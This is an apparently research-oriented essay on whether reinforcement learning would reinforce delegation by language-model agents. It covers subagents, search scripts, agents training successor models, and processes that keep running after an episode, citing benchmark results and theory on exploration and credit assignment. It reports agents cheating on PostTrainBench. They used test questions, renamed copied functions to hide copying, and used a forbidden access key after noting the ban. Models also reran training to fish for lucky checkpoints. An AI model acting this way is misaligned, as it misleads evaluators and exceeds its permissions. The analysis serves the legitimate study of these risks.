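The gain from using subagents was small. With GPT-5.6 Sol, subagents raised the average score from 67.7 to 70.6 per cent on NL2Repo, at 3.8 times the cost, and from 76.2 to 77.4 per cent on ProgramBench, at 3.2 times the cost. On ProgramBench, the gain was 1.5 points with the later GPT-6 Sol and 4.7 points with GPT-6.1 Sol, although one task accounted for 2.5 of the 4.7 points. Two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, so the benefit of subagents would be hard to see in any one pair of runs. With a cheaper model for the subagents, the final score was lower than the single agent's.

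Whether delegation earns more could depend on whether the limit is on time or spending. Five minutes into the NL2Repo tasks, the runs with subagents had passed 47.2 per cent of the tests and the single agent 16.9 per cent. After each had spent three dollars, the single agent had passed 67.1 per cent and the runs with subagents 31.5 per cent. If the reward were the share of tests passed, delegation would earn 0.30 more under the time limit and 0.36 less under the spending limit. A training environment that limited only time would reward delegation for using more computing, the same loophole that Armstrong described for limits on computer cycles.

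Subagents helped more on hard ProgramBench tasks, and Lyu and colleagues examined 16 of these tasks to find out why. They read 17 of the single agent's runs by hand and found that it always stopped right after one of its own checks passed, while many hidden tests still failed. They then added a sentence telling the single agent to try out the original program's whole interface first and to check every recorded behaviour before finishing.

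| Model | Single agent's score | Gain from subagents | Gain from the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4 | +8.8 | +6.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5 | +6.0 | +0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5 | +2.8 | −1.5 |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the sentence recovered about three quarters of the average gain from subagents and raised the cost by 50 per cent, whereas subagents raised it by 275 per cent. On one task, rebuilding a database tool, the agent scored 47 per cent with neither, 75 per cent with the sentence and 77 per cent with subagents. But the median gain was only 1.3 points from the sentence, compared with 4.9 from subagents, so a few tasks account for much of the sentence's average gain.

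GPT-6.1 Sol already worked for about twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol before stopping, so there was less for either change to add. This suggests that delegation may have to compete with simpler behaviors during training. If a policy can earn most of the same reward by learning to check its work more carefully, delegating adds only the remainder.

Lyu and colleagues also ran three hard tasks for much longer, telling the agents to continue each time they stopped. On delta, a program that displays differences between files, the setup with subagents finished with a clearly higher score even at equal cost, with both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol working alone put all 7,728 lines of its code in one file, while the main agent and its subagents wrote 22 files.

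An overlong context explained part of the difference. On delta, a single GPT-6.1 Sol agent that continued its old conversation spent an hour on syntax highlighting, and six hours later it still passed only the same tests. When the researchers cleared its context every three hours, it nearly caught up with the setup that used subagents. With GPT-5.6 Sol, clearing the context did not close the gap.

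Combining the subagents' work could also go wrong. On solar, a compiler task, the main agent added an error check that rejected any string followed by a line break, which broke every import line. The 27 checks it ran afterwards all used one-line programs, so they missed the fault. The single agent ended with a higher score on that task. Most of these comparisons rest on one to three runs, so they show that a long task can produce a positive gap at equal cost, but not how often this happens.

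### Training another model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) measured how well AI agents can train another model. Each agent received a small base model, one target test, internet access and ten hours on a single H100 GPU. It had to build the training process from scratch and submit an improved model. The benchmark used four base models and seven tests, covering mathematics, coding, science, creative writing, health advice and function calling (writing correct requests to software tools).

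The best agent, running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, produced models with a weighted average score of 23.2 per cent. The untrained base models scored 7.5 per cent, and the versions that their developers had trained for general use scored 51.1 per cent. Putting a few worked examples in the base models' prompts, which needs no training, raised their score to 18.1 per cent, so ten hours of the agent's work gained only about five percentage points over prompting.

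Agents did better on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's Gemma models to score 89 per cent on function calling, while Google's own version scored 67 per cent. The agent was training only for that task, whereas Google had trained its version for many purposes. A specialised successor may therefore be worth building even when the agent could not train a good general assistant.

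Setup problems took up much of the time. In one run, Opus 4.5 began training a model on about 203,000 coding examples, but the job timed out after nearly six hours, when it was 38 per cent complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, then had to find a missing configuration file before it could test the result. After more than nine hours, the trained model's score on the coding test had risen from 0 to 37.3 per cent.

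PostTrainBench measures only the first term of the reward gap, the reward from training another model, because the agents were not allowed to answer the test questions themselves. The second term, the reward from doing the task directly, would often be larger. The models that Opus 4.6 trained scored 41 per cent on grade-school arithmetic problems, which Opus 4.6 could have answered far more reliably itself. Training a small successor makes more sense when the policy is too slow or expensive to do all the work, or lacks a skill that the successor could learn.

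Some agents cheated at the training task. Rank and colleagues had a language model check for cheating, and they replaced the score of any run it caught with the untrained model's score. It flagged 23 cases of agents using test material, including 12 in Opus 4.6's 84 runs. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science test and repeated them ten times so that its model would memorize them. Opus 4.6 once copied coding problems from the test and changed the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to use an OpenAI access key to generate training data, but it used the key for that purpose several hours later, after repeated failures.

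Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 gave up on training a model and submitted the official version of that model instead. Using an existing optimizer is much easier than building one, so where ready-made models are available, the relevant gain from training a new one is the gain over using those. Shortcuts that involve no delegation belong in the second term of the gap, because if a policy can find the answers and the scorer accepts them, building an optimizer adds nothing to its reward.

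### Inventing a better training method

Agents can build a successor with standard methods, but building one that learns better than existing methods allow is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time and asked them to devise a new training technique that would beat a strong baseline. The comparison was a recent technique invented by humans, which neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

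GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain when scores were compared after similar amounts of time. A more generous assessment gave 35 per cent, but Sol's method slowed training considerably. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Newer models that already knew the human method also fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing it, and Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several negative experiments. The models therefore had trouble implementing a known idea as well as inventing a new one. The test is weaker evidence about simpler delegation, because a policy can often gain from a search program or training method that already exists.

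When their methods did not work, both GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs, which allowed chance to produce better scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten equally good runs averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. When a noisy scorer counts only the best result, a search can therefore earn extra reward without improving anything. Epoch AI's researchers excluded these gains, but an automatic reward in training might not.

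### Whether low success settles the matter

The scores are changing quickly, so these results don't settle whether building an optimizer earns enough for training to discover it. On PostTrainBench, the best result rose from 9.9 per cent with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2 per cent with Opus 4.6 in about six months. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives newer results for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.5 raised that model's average score from 4.5 to 27.5 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 36.5 per cent. The official version scores 44.8 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier four-model average, but they put GPT-5.6 Sol about four fifths of the way from the untrained model to the official one.

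Other evidence supports this. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol post-trained Luna from a fairly underspecified prompt. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation organization METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a supply of practice tasks for teaching models to do post-training.

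More capable models do not necessarily gain more from delegating, because they also get better at doing the task directly. On the hard tasks that Lyu and colleagues studied, the gain from subagents shrank over three generations of models, mainly because the newest model did much better alone. As models improve, the tasks on which delegation helps may shift from today's hard tasks to harder ones.

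An average over many tasks can also hide the cases where delegation helps. When Lyu and colleagues repeated part of their study with Anthropic's Opus 5.5, subagents raised the average score on ten ProgramBench tasks by 4.7 points. Nearly all of that gain came from three tasks, where subagents added between 12.6 and 18.6 points. On six others, the main agent started at most two subagents and the scores hardly changed. Because GRPO compares attempts at the same task, it could reinforce delegation on the three tasks where it helped and leave direct work in place on the rest. A policy could therefore learn to delegate even if delegation raises the average score only slightly, provided the training tasks include some that the policy cannot do well alone.

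## Exploration: how often training would try delegation

Even where delegation would increase reward, training can reinforce it only after the policy has delegated successfully in some rollouts. Language-model training explores mostly by sampling from the current policy. Sampling includes no separate search for strategies the policy doesn't already produce, so how often training tries delegation depends on the policy's current probability of delegating.

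In the simplest form of GRPO, each attempt gets a push equal to its reward minus the average reward of its group. Suppose the policy draws 16 timetables for a difficult school and all of them have clashes. Every reward is 0, so the average is 0 and no attempt gets a push. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this a zero-advantage group in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, and point out that the problems most in need of a new approach are the most likely to produce such groups. If one of the 16 attempts had run a search script and succeeded, it would have received a push of 15/16, and the policy would have become more likely to run such a script.

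### Coverage and the cost of finding a rare answer

Coverage is how much probability the sampling policy gives to the behaviours that earn high reward. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure it as

C = E[1/π(Y*|x)],

where Y* is the set of best responses to a request x and the average runs over requests. C is the average number of attempts the policy needs to produce a best response, so a low number means good coverage. If only delegation earns the top reward, and the policy delegates successfully once in a thousand attempts, C is 1,000.

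*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) proves that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. For reinforcement learning, the paper says only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. It also finds that a model's general skill at predicting text is a poor guide to its coverage. On a graph-reasoning task, the model's coverage sometimes got worse during training while its overall fit to the data kept improving.

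Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, connect coverage to the KL penalty. Their coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the probability that the best KL-regularized policy gives a response and the probability that the reference model gives it:

C_cov = max π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

In the earlier example, where the best policy raises delegation from one in ten million to 98 per cent, C_cov is about 9.8 million. Under the main lower bound, the number of samples an algorithm must draw grows at least as fast as the smaller of C_cov and exp(R_max/β), where R_max is the maximum reward. The second term appears because the best policy can't multiply any response's probability by more than exp(R_max/β). Lowering β therefore allows the best policy to make rarer responses common, and rarer responses take longer to find.

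The theorem rests on strong assumptions. Training adjusts only a linear layer on top of fixed features, and the algorithm can learn about responses only by sampling them and can't query the rewards of a large share of all possible responses. The proof uses a worst case in which only one hidden response earns the high reward. The full statement has 1/(2β) in the exponent, so the result shows how the required number of rollouts grows but doesn't predict it for a given run. Foster and colleagues also show that an algorithm that seeks out informative responses needs few reward measurements, but it still has to draw the samples.

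*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) reaches a similarly pessimistic result in a different setting. When the reward depends only on the final outcome, any training algorithm may, in the worst case, need exponentially many reward measurements to improve much on the base model. Neither theorem shows that learning to delegate is a worst case.

A policy's coverage can also get worse during training, even while the reward improves. Huang and colleagues constructed an example in which the base model needs at most six attempts on average to give a best response, but a basic policy-gradient method drives the probability of that response almost to zero and then needs exponentially many steps to recover it. They used exact gradients, so sampling noise did not cause the collapse. A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent it. The penalty has to be weak to allow nearly the maximum reward,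 and a weak penalty pulls the policy back only after the probability has fallen very far.

Delegation could disappear in the same way. Suppose good direct work earns a reward of 0.8 and rises from 50 to 99 per cent of rollouts. Everything else then shrinks from 50 to 1 per cent. If delegation shrinks in proportion, it becomes 50 times rarer, even though it would have earned more.

Huang and colleagues show that resetting the reference model to the latest policy can prevent this. Each stage can then use a strong penalty, and the stages together still produce a large improvement. If training solves each stage accurately enough, then for most requests every intermediate policy gives a best response at least half as often as the base model did. Their proof that practical algorithms can be this accurate again assumes a policy with fixed features. Resets weaken the total restraint, as the earlier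 calculation showed, and may also keep a rare strategy from disappearing as soon. But training still has to find the strategy first, and the number of samples needed still grows with the base model's C.

### How many successes training needs

A single success may not be enough. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how many are needed in a small puzzle world. A key usually opens a locked chest, but it sometimes jams, and in a few games the lock has changed and only another tool, like a hammer, will work. After two failures with the key, switching tools is more likely to work than trying the key again. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on nine million scripted games, which let them control how often a model would switch before reinforcement learning began. They then trained the models with GRPO, without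 a KL penalty, for about 100,000 attempts.

Nine of ten runs with small groups learned to switch when one in 23 of the relevant decisions in the scripted games was a switch, but none of 90 runs did when the share was one in 232 or lower. Training instead reduced the small probability the model had given to switching by between a quarter and a half, because the key kept earning rewards.

Whether a run learned to switch depended on the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win, which the researchers could calculate before training. With about 10 such groups expected, one run in ten learned to switch. With 35, half did, and with 80, nine in ten did. A strong KL penalty raised the number needed by about half. When the runs that had failed at one in 232 were given four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 succeeded, so switching had been too rare to find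 only with the original number of attempts.

For a very rare behaviour, two successes almost never fall in the same group, so the number of successful groups is about the same as the number of successful rollouts. If 35 successes were also the threshold for delegation, a behaviour with a probability of one in ten million would need about 350 million rollouts for an even chance of being learned. In a run of a million rollouts, a behaviour would need a base probability of about one in 29,000 to have the same chance. These figures are rough because the threshold comes from one puzzle world and models with at most 85 million parameters, and it doubled or tripled at a lower learning rate.

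The successes don't all have to come from the same task. The puzzle world had nine test rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool, and most runs learned to switch to the alternative on all nine or on none. In one run the policy never tried the alternative on one of the rules, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned the general habit from the other rules. This fits the earlier suggestion that a habit of delegating could spread from one task to others. Showing the same 400 problems eight times instead of once also raised the number of successful runs from one in ten to all ten.

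### Delegation as a combination lock

Delegation often requires several steps to go right. To have a search program draw up a timetable, a policy has to write the program, give it the right constraints, wait for it and copy out the result. In a simple model, the policy must complete k steps, each with probability q of success, and is rewarded only if it completes them all. The first success then takes q^−k rollouts on average. With q = 0.3, that is about 412 rollouts for five steps and about 29 billion for twenty, although the KL penalty for the longer sequence is only four times as large.

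Small changes to the training setup reduce the second number enormously.

| Setup | Rollouts for 5 steps | Rollouts for 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only at the end | 412 | 29 billion |
| Up to three tries at each step | 8 | 4,500 |
| Tasks that grow by five steps at a time | 412 | 1,650 |
| Demonstrations that raise q to 0.8 | 3 | 87 |
| A reward for each new step | 17 | 67 |

The rows for growing tasks and stepwise rewards assume that the policy performs each rewarded part reliably before it moves on. In practice, learning each part would take more than one success, so the true figures would be higher. They would still grow in proportion to the number of steps, while the figure for a reward only at the end multiplies with every step.

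The row with three tries matters most for coding agents, because an agent that can read an error message and try again within the same episode does not have to get each step right the first time. The steps are also unlikely to be independent, since a model that begins a search program will probably finish it. The real probability may therefore be far higher than the product of the steps' separate probabilities.

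Foster and colleagues describe a formal counterpart to the lock. The best policy might make each of a response's H parts at most twice as likely as the reference model does, yet make the whole response 2^H times as likely, or about a million times for H = 20. The computation their algorithm needs depends on the ratio for each part, provided that it can return to a partly completed response and explore from there, and that the best policy has a suitably simple form. For an agent, returning to that point would mean restoring the computer to its state partway through a task, which ordinary GRPO does not do.

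*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) shows that a prior demonstration can greatly improve the results of reinforcement learning. On one competition mathematics problem, a model that had already learned the correct derivation quickly reached about 85 per cent accuracy during reinforcement learning. The unmodified model stalled near 10 per cent because it rarely sampled the complete chain of reasoning. In a separate test that rewarded models for producing a particular quotation, those that initially gave it almost no probability failed to learn it.

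### Can reinforcement learning reach beyond the base model?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can find behaviour that the base model could not produce. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 roughly measures how many problems the model can solve at all.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case that it can't, at least with the methods of the time. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved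 about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but lowered pass@256.

To check whether the base models had merely guessed the right answers, Yue and colleagues read a base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it could solve. They found a valid derivation for 24 of the 25 problems. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. Learning from a stronger model's written solutions did enlarge the set of problems a model could solve.

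*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) defends the opposite view. It cites ProRL, which prolongs training and resets the reference model, and which expanded what a model could do on letter puzzles where its base model was weak. Such training uses a broad mixture of data, so it is hard to tell how a model learned something new. Sun and colleagues therefore invented a small programming language, based on an old computer game about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen solutions in it. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on 742 puzzles from one family and tested it on 100 others from the same family. Before training, its pass@128 on the test puzzles was zero.

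Training made no progress when it rewarded only fully correct programs. The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. Programs soon began to pass some tests, but almost none passed all of them. At that stage the researchers switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, or about 350,000 attempts at 768 per step, fewer than 1 per cent of programs were fully correct. The success rate then jumped to nearly 100 per cent.

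The pass@128 of zero means that about 12,800 attempts all failed. That would happen 28 per cent of the time even if the base model succeeded once in 10,000 attempts on average, so the result doesn't rule out a small chance of success. The experiment shows that partial rewards can make a behaviour reliable even if it was initially too rare for a large test to detect, but it doesn't show that training created the behaviour from nothing.

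Recent studies support parts of both views. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a model answered correctly only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, with a single-attempt success rate of 23.5 per cent. In a separate experiment, 2,000 more training steps after an apparent plateau modestly improved reasoning. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model, reports that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 continued to climb.

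A model can also gain new abilities that don't show up in its total score. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but more problems that had been solvable became unsolvable, so the overall pass@256 did not show the gain.

Cai and colleagues found that a few demonstrations could help reinforcement learning expand the range of problems a model can solve. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 solutions per problem to find the limit of what the model could solve. They then gave it a stronger model's worked solutions to 20 problems near that limit before continuing with GRPO. Over five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by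 0.5 points.

The debate is therefore now mainly about when reinforcement learning finds new solutions. Ordinary training on right-or-wrong rewards mostly makes a model's existing solutions more frequent, although it sometimes finds a few new ones. Partial rewards, longer training and a few demonstrations can help it find more.

Failure at pass@256 is also a weaker obstacle to delegation than it sounds. A behaviour that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2.5 per cent chance of appearing among 256 samples, but it would appear about 100 times in a million rollouts. Pass@k also counts solved problems regardless of method, so a policy that can already solve a problem without delegating could go from almost never delegating to always delegating with no change in pass@256.

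### Relaxing the penalty at the decisive moment

Yue and colleagues found that a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This suggests that the penalty suppressed rare strategies, although it might seem likely to preserve them because it keeps the policy close to the varied behaviour of the reference model.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2026) explains how training loses variety that the optimal policy π* would keep. KL-regularized training minimizes KL(π‖π*), which penalizes wrong answers heavily but penalizes dropping one kind of correct answer fairly lightly. The paper's team trained a theorem-proving model with a different measure of distance that penalizes such omissions more, and achieved higher pass@256 than the other methods they tested. This kind of change could help a policy keep a delegation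 strategy that it already samples.

Another approach is to loosen the penalty only where a new decision is needed. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 to add numbers by writing out each step. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it longer numbers, rewarding only a correct final answer. The model's success depended on a few critical tokens, where its working reached an unfamiliar extra digit. A mistake there nearly always made the answer wrong, and the pre-trained model was much less certain about these tokens than about the rest.

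Vassoyan and colleagues therefore multiplied the penalty at each token by the reference model's certainty, raised to a power. They defined certainty as 1 − H/H_max, where H is the entropy of the reference model's prediction for the next token and H_max is the largest possible entropy. When a model trained on numbers of up to seven digits had to learn eight-digit addition, this version clearly outperformed the standard penalty, which often pulled the critical tokens back to their original probabilities. The evidence is limited to one small model and one simple task.

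This method would help delegation only if the reference model is already undecided about it. Suppose there are 100 possible next tokens and the power is 10. If the reference model is evenly split between starting a table and starting a script, the penalty falls to about a fifth of its normal strength. If the reference model would start a script only once in ten million tries, its certainty is almost 1 and the penalty barely changes. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address an overconfident reference model.

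*SAGE*, a 2026 paper on mathematical reasoning, changes the reference model's distribution instead of the strength of the KL penalty. It argues that the penalty can concentrate training on strategies that are already dominant, but that removing it may let models exploit flaws in the reward. SAGE uses signals such as the model's uncertainty to reshape the reference at points where several solution paths look plausible, gently encouraging the less common ones. The paper reports that models trained this way solved more problems and used a wider range of strategies.

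If the reshaped reference raises the odds of delegation tenfold, the formula for the optimal policy implies that the optimal odds also rise tenfold. But the rollouts still come from the policy being trained, so the first delegation is no more likely until training has moved that policy towards the new reference.

### Base probabilities for the three grades

The three grades of delegation probably start from very different base probabilities. The guesses below are for tasks that suit delegation, and they count only attempts that work and earn more reward than direct work would.

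| Behaviour | Guessed base probability | Rollouts to the first success | Rollouts to 35 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Calling a supplied subagent | 1 in 100 | 100 | 3,500 |
| (b) Writing a search script | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 35,000 |
| (b) Training a model without being asked | 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 35 million |
| (c) Starting a process that runs itself after the episode | 1 in 100 million | 100 million | 3.5 billion |

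A million rollouts on suitable tasks would probably be enough to find subagents and search scripts, but not model training or self-running processes. This would hold even if the guessed rate were nearly 300 times too high for subagents and nearly 30 times too high for search scripts. To be found, model training would have to be about 35 times more common than guessed, and self-running processes about 3,500 times. If only one training task in a hundred suits delegation, every behaviour would need a hundred times as many rollouts, and search scripts would no longer reach the threshold within a million.

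The policy should call a supplied subagent fairly often, because the designers describe the tool in the prompt and the policy can call it with one sentence. Designers can raise the probability of a call close to 1 by using the prompt to tell the policy to delegate. They can also reward the policy directly for starting subagents.

Models that write code should also write search scripts fairly often, since a loop that tries many candidates and keeps the best is a standard programming pattern. The repeated training runs in Epoch AI's test were a crude search of this kind, which suggests that capable agents may start one without being told to when the task already involves running experiments.

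Training a new model is much closer to the long combination lock. The agents in PostTrainBench managed it, but the benchmark instructed them to, so their success rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would try it unprompted. Episodes long enough for such work are also expensive, so a developer is less likely to run a million of them.

Grade (c) also requires the process to keep running without help, find useful work and earn some reward before the episode ends. A policy might produce the first parts of this sequence fairly often, for example by leaving a background job running, but such a job is usually not an optimizer that earns reward.

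These probabilities also depend on what the reference model has already learned. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes evidence that changing the mixture of pre-training data changes which behaviours reinforcement learning later amplifies. If that data includes many examples of agents starting subagents or training models, the reference model should be more likely to do the same. A policy that reasons before acting may also work out that delegation would help, which could make delegation far more likely than if it depended on a chance sequence of unusual tokens.

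Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues measured base probabilities exactly by reading the probability of the rare move from the model at each decision point. Yue and colleagues estimated theirs through repeated sampling. Both studied puzzle moves or solutions to problems rather than decisions to delegate. Repeated sampling quickly becomes impractical for rare behaviour. If 10,000 attempts contain no successful delegation, the probability could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. Reading probabilities directly from the model avoids much of this problem, and a developer could do this for calls to a subagent because they begin with a fixed format. It would be harder for search scripts, because a model can write one in many different ways.

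## Credit assignment: whether a late reward strengthens the decision to delegate

A rollout in which delegation succeeds may contain thousands of tokens, and the reward usually comes only at the end. The reward does not directly identify which tokens caused the success, so the simplest methods make all of them more likely and rely on other rollouts to cancel the increases for tokens that did not help. Whether the decision to delegate becomes more likely overall depends on how the update is computed.

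### The policy gradient

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, start from the average reward. Let τ be a rollout, R(τ) its reward and p_θ(τ) its probability when the network has weights θ. The average reward is

J(θ) = Σ p_θ(τ)·R(τ),

summed over every possible rollout. Training moves the weights in the direction that raises J fastest, which is the gradient Σ R(τ)·∇p_θ(τ). Nobody can compute a sum over all possible rollouts, but the identity ∇p = p·∇log p turns it into an average over rollouts that the policy samples:

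∇J = E[R(τ)·∇log p_θ(τ)].

The logarithm of a rollout's probability is a sum, with one term for each of the policy's actions and one for each response from the environment. The environment's terms do not depend on the weights, so their gradients are zero. This leaves

∇J = E[R(τ)·Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t)],

where a_t is the policy's next token and s_t is everything that came before it. Each sampled token gets a push in proportion to the reward of the whole rollout.

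If a subagent's weights are fixed, its replies are part of the environment, and their probabilities drop out of the gradient for the same reason they cancel in the KL divergence. The update then acts only on the policy's choices: starting the subagent, wording the instruction and using the answer. Some methods train both the policy and the subagent. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) does this and also corrects how subagents inherit credit for the outcome.

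Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. The probabilities of the possible next tokens always sum to one, so a push that is the same for all of them cancels out. The same argument removes any reward that arrived before the token. What remains is the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the average later reward from situation s, and Q(s, a) is the average if the policy takes action a there and then continues as usual. Delegation has a positive advantage when, from the same point, it earns more than the policy's usual mix of choices.

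### One success among eight rollouts

GRPO uses the group's average reward μ as the baseline, and its full formula also divides by the group's standard deviation σ:

Â_i = (R_i − μ)/σ.

Suppose the policy draws up eight timetables, and only the one for which it started a subagent has no clashes. The average reward is 1/8, and the standard deviation is √(1/8 × 7/8), or about 0.33. The success gets an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, and each failure gets about −0.38. Every token of the successful rollout gets the same 2.65, whether it belongs to the sentence that started the subagent or to a polite remark at the end.

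GRPO helps rare successes by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that for right-or-wrong rewards, the group's total update is σ times the difference between the average direction of the successes and that of the failures. σ is 0.33 for one success in eight and 0.5 for four in eight, so the lone success produces an update about two thirds as strong. Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, scales the update by σ² instead, which reduces the ratio to 44 per cent. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, each represented by a single adjustable number, GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled.

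The length of a rollout can also change how much credit the decision to delegate gets. The original GRPO formula divides each rollout's contribution to the update by its number of tokens. A policy that delegates may write 500 tokens where direct work would take 5,000, because the subagent's tokens do not count as its own. Each token in the shorter rollout would then get ten times the weight, so training would strengthen delegation faster after successes and weaken it faster after failures. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning, most training libraries now average over all the tokens in the group instead. This gives the tokens in both rollouts the same weight.

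### Delay and noise

Many reinforcement learning methods discount later rewards by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.999, a reward that comes 10,000 tokens after a decision to delegate would count for less than one twenty-thousandth of its value, so it would barely strengthen that decision. Language-model training usually sets γ to 1. Shen and colleagues explain that the total reward stays finite without discounting because every episode ends. A decision at the start of the rollout then gets the same credit for the final reward as the last token does. Wall-clock time doesn't reduce credit either, so a subagent can work for six hours without weakening the credit for delegating, provided it reports back before the episode ends.

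The reward is a noisy measure of whether delegating helped, because everything else in the rollout affects it too. Suppose direct work succeeds half the time and delegation succeeds 60 per cent of the time. With n delegating rollouts, the measured success rate has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/n). At n = 100 this is about 5 percentage points, so the true difference of 10 points is about two standard errors. If the policy delegates in 1 per cent of its rollouts, collecting those 100 takes about 10,000 rollouts. With only ten delegating rollouts, there is a 17 per cent chance that fewer than half succeed, which would make delegation look worse than direct work.

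The training updates lead to the same number as a statistical test would. If the policy delegates with probability q and delegation adds Δ to the average reward, N rollouts add up to a push towards delegation of about NqΔ. The random pushes add up to about 0.5·√(Nq) when the probability of success is near 50%. For q = 0.01, Δ = 0.1 and N = 10,000, the useful push is 10 and the random one is about 5. With fewer rollouts, chance has a large influence on whether delegation becomes more or less common.

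The number of rollouts rises with the square of the inverse gain, so small gains are very hard to see.

| Direct success | Success with delegation | Share of rollouts that delegate | Delegating rollouts needed | Total rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 1% | 7 | 700 |
| 50% | 60% | 1% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.1% | 100 | 100,000 |
| 50% | 53% | 1% | 1,100 | 110,000 |

Lyu and colleagues measured a gain of about three points for subagents on NL2Repo, but their scores were shares of tests passed, which are much less noisy than a single pass or fail. Repeated runs differed by 7 points on average, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 6 points. If every task showed the same three-point gain, about 18 delegating rollouts would be enough to detect it, or 1,800 rollouts in total if 1 per cent of them delegate. Partial credit therefore helps with credit assignment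 as well as exploration.

The KL penalty avoids this problem because it applies directly to each unusual decision, so it doesn't have to be averaged over thousands of rollouts. Even after training detects a 10-point gain from delegating, a β of 0.05 limits the increase in the odds of delegating to about sevenfold, if the remaining failures are due to chance.

### When only delegation succeeds

The result is different on a task that the policy cannot do alone. Suppose delegation succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the policy again delegates in 1 per cent of its rollouts. Ten thousand rollouts would contain about 60 successes, all involving delegation.

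Most of the other rollouts produce no update under GRPO. Bay and Yearick give the probability that a group of G rollouts produces no update as p^G + (1−p)^G, where p is the overall success rate. Here p is 0.006, so about 95 per cent of groups of eight contain only failures and produce no update. The other 5 per cent nearly always contain one success, with an advantage of 2.65. Averaged over successes and failures, a delegating rollout's advantage is about 1.6. In the earlier example, where direct work succeeds half the time, the average is only about 0.2, and nearly every group also changes the policy for reasons unrelated to delegation.

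So the first success already makes delegation more likely, although it may take dozens of successes before the model delegates consistently, as it did in the puzzle world of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues. The first successes also strengthen whatever else those rollouts contained, such as an odd file name. These incidental features tend to average out because they vary between successes, while delegation is present in all of them.

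### Two observations about long rollouts

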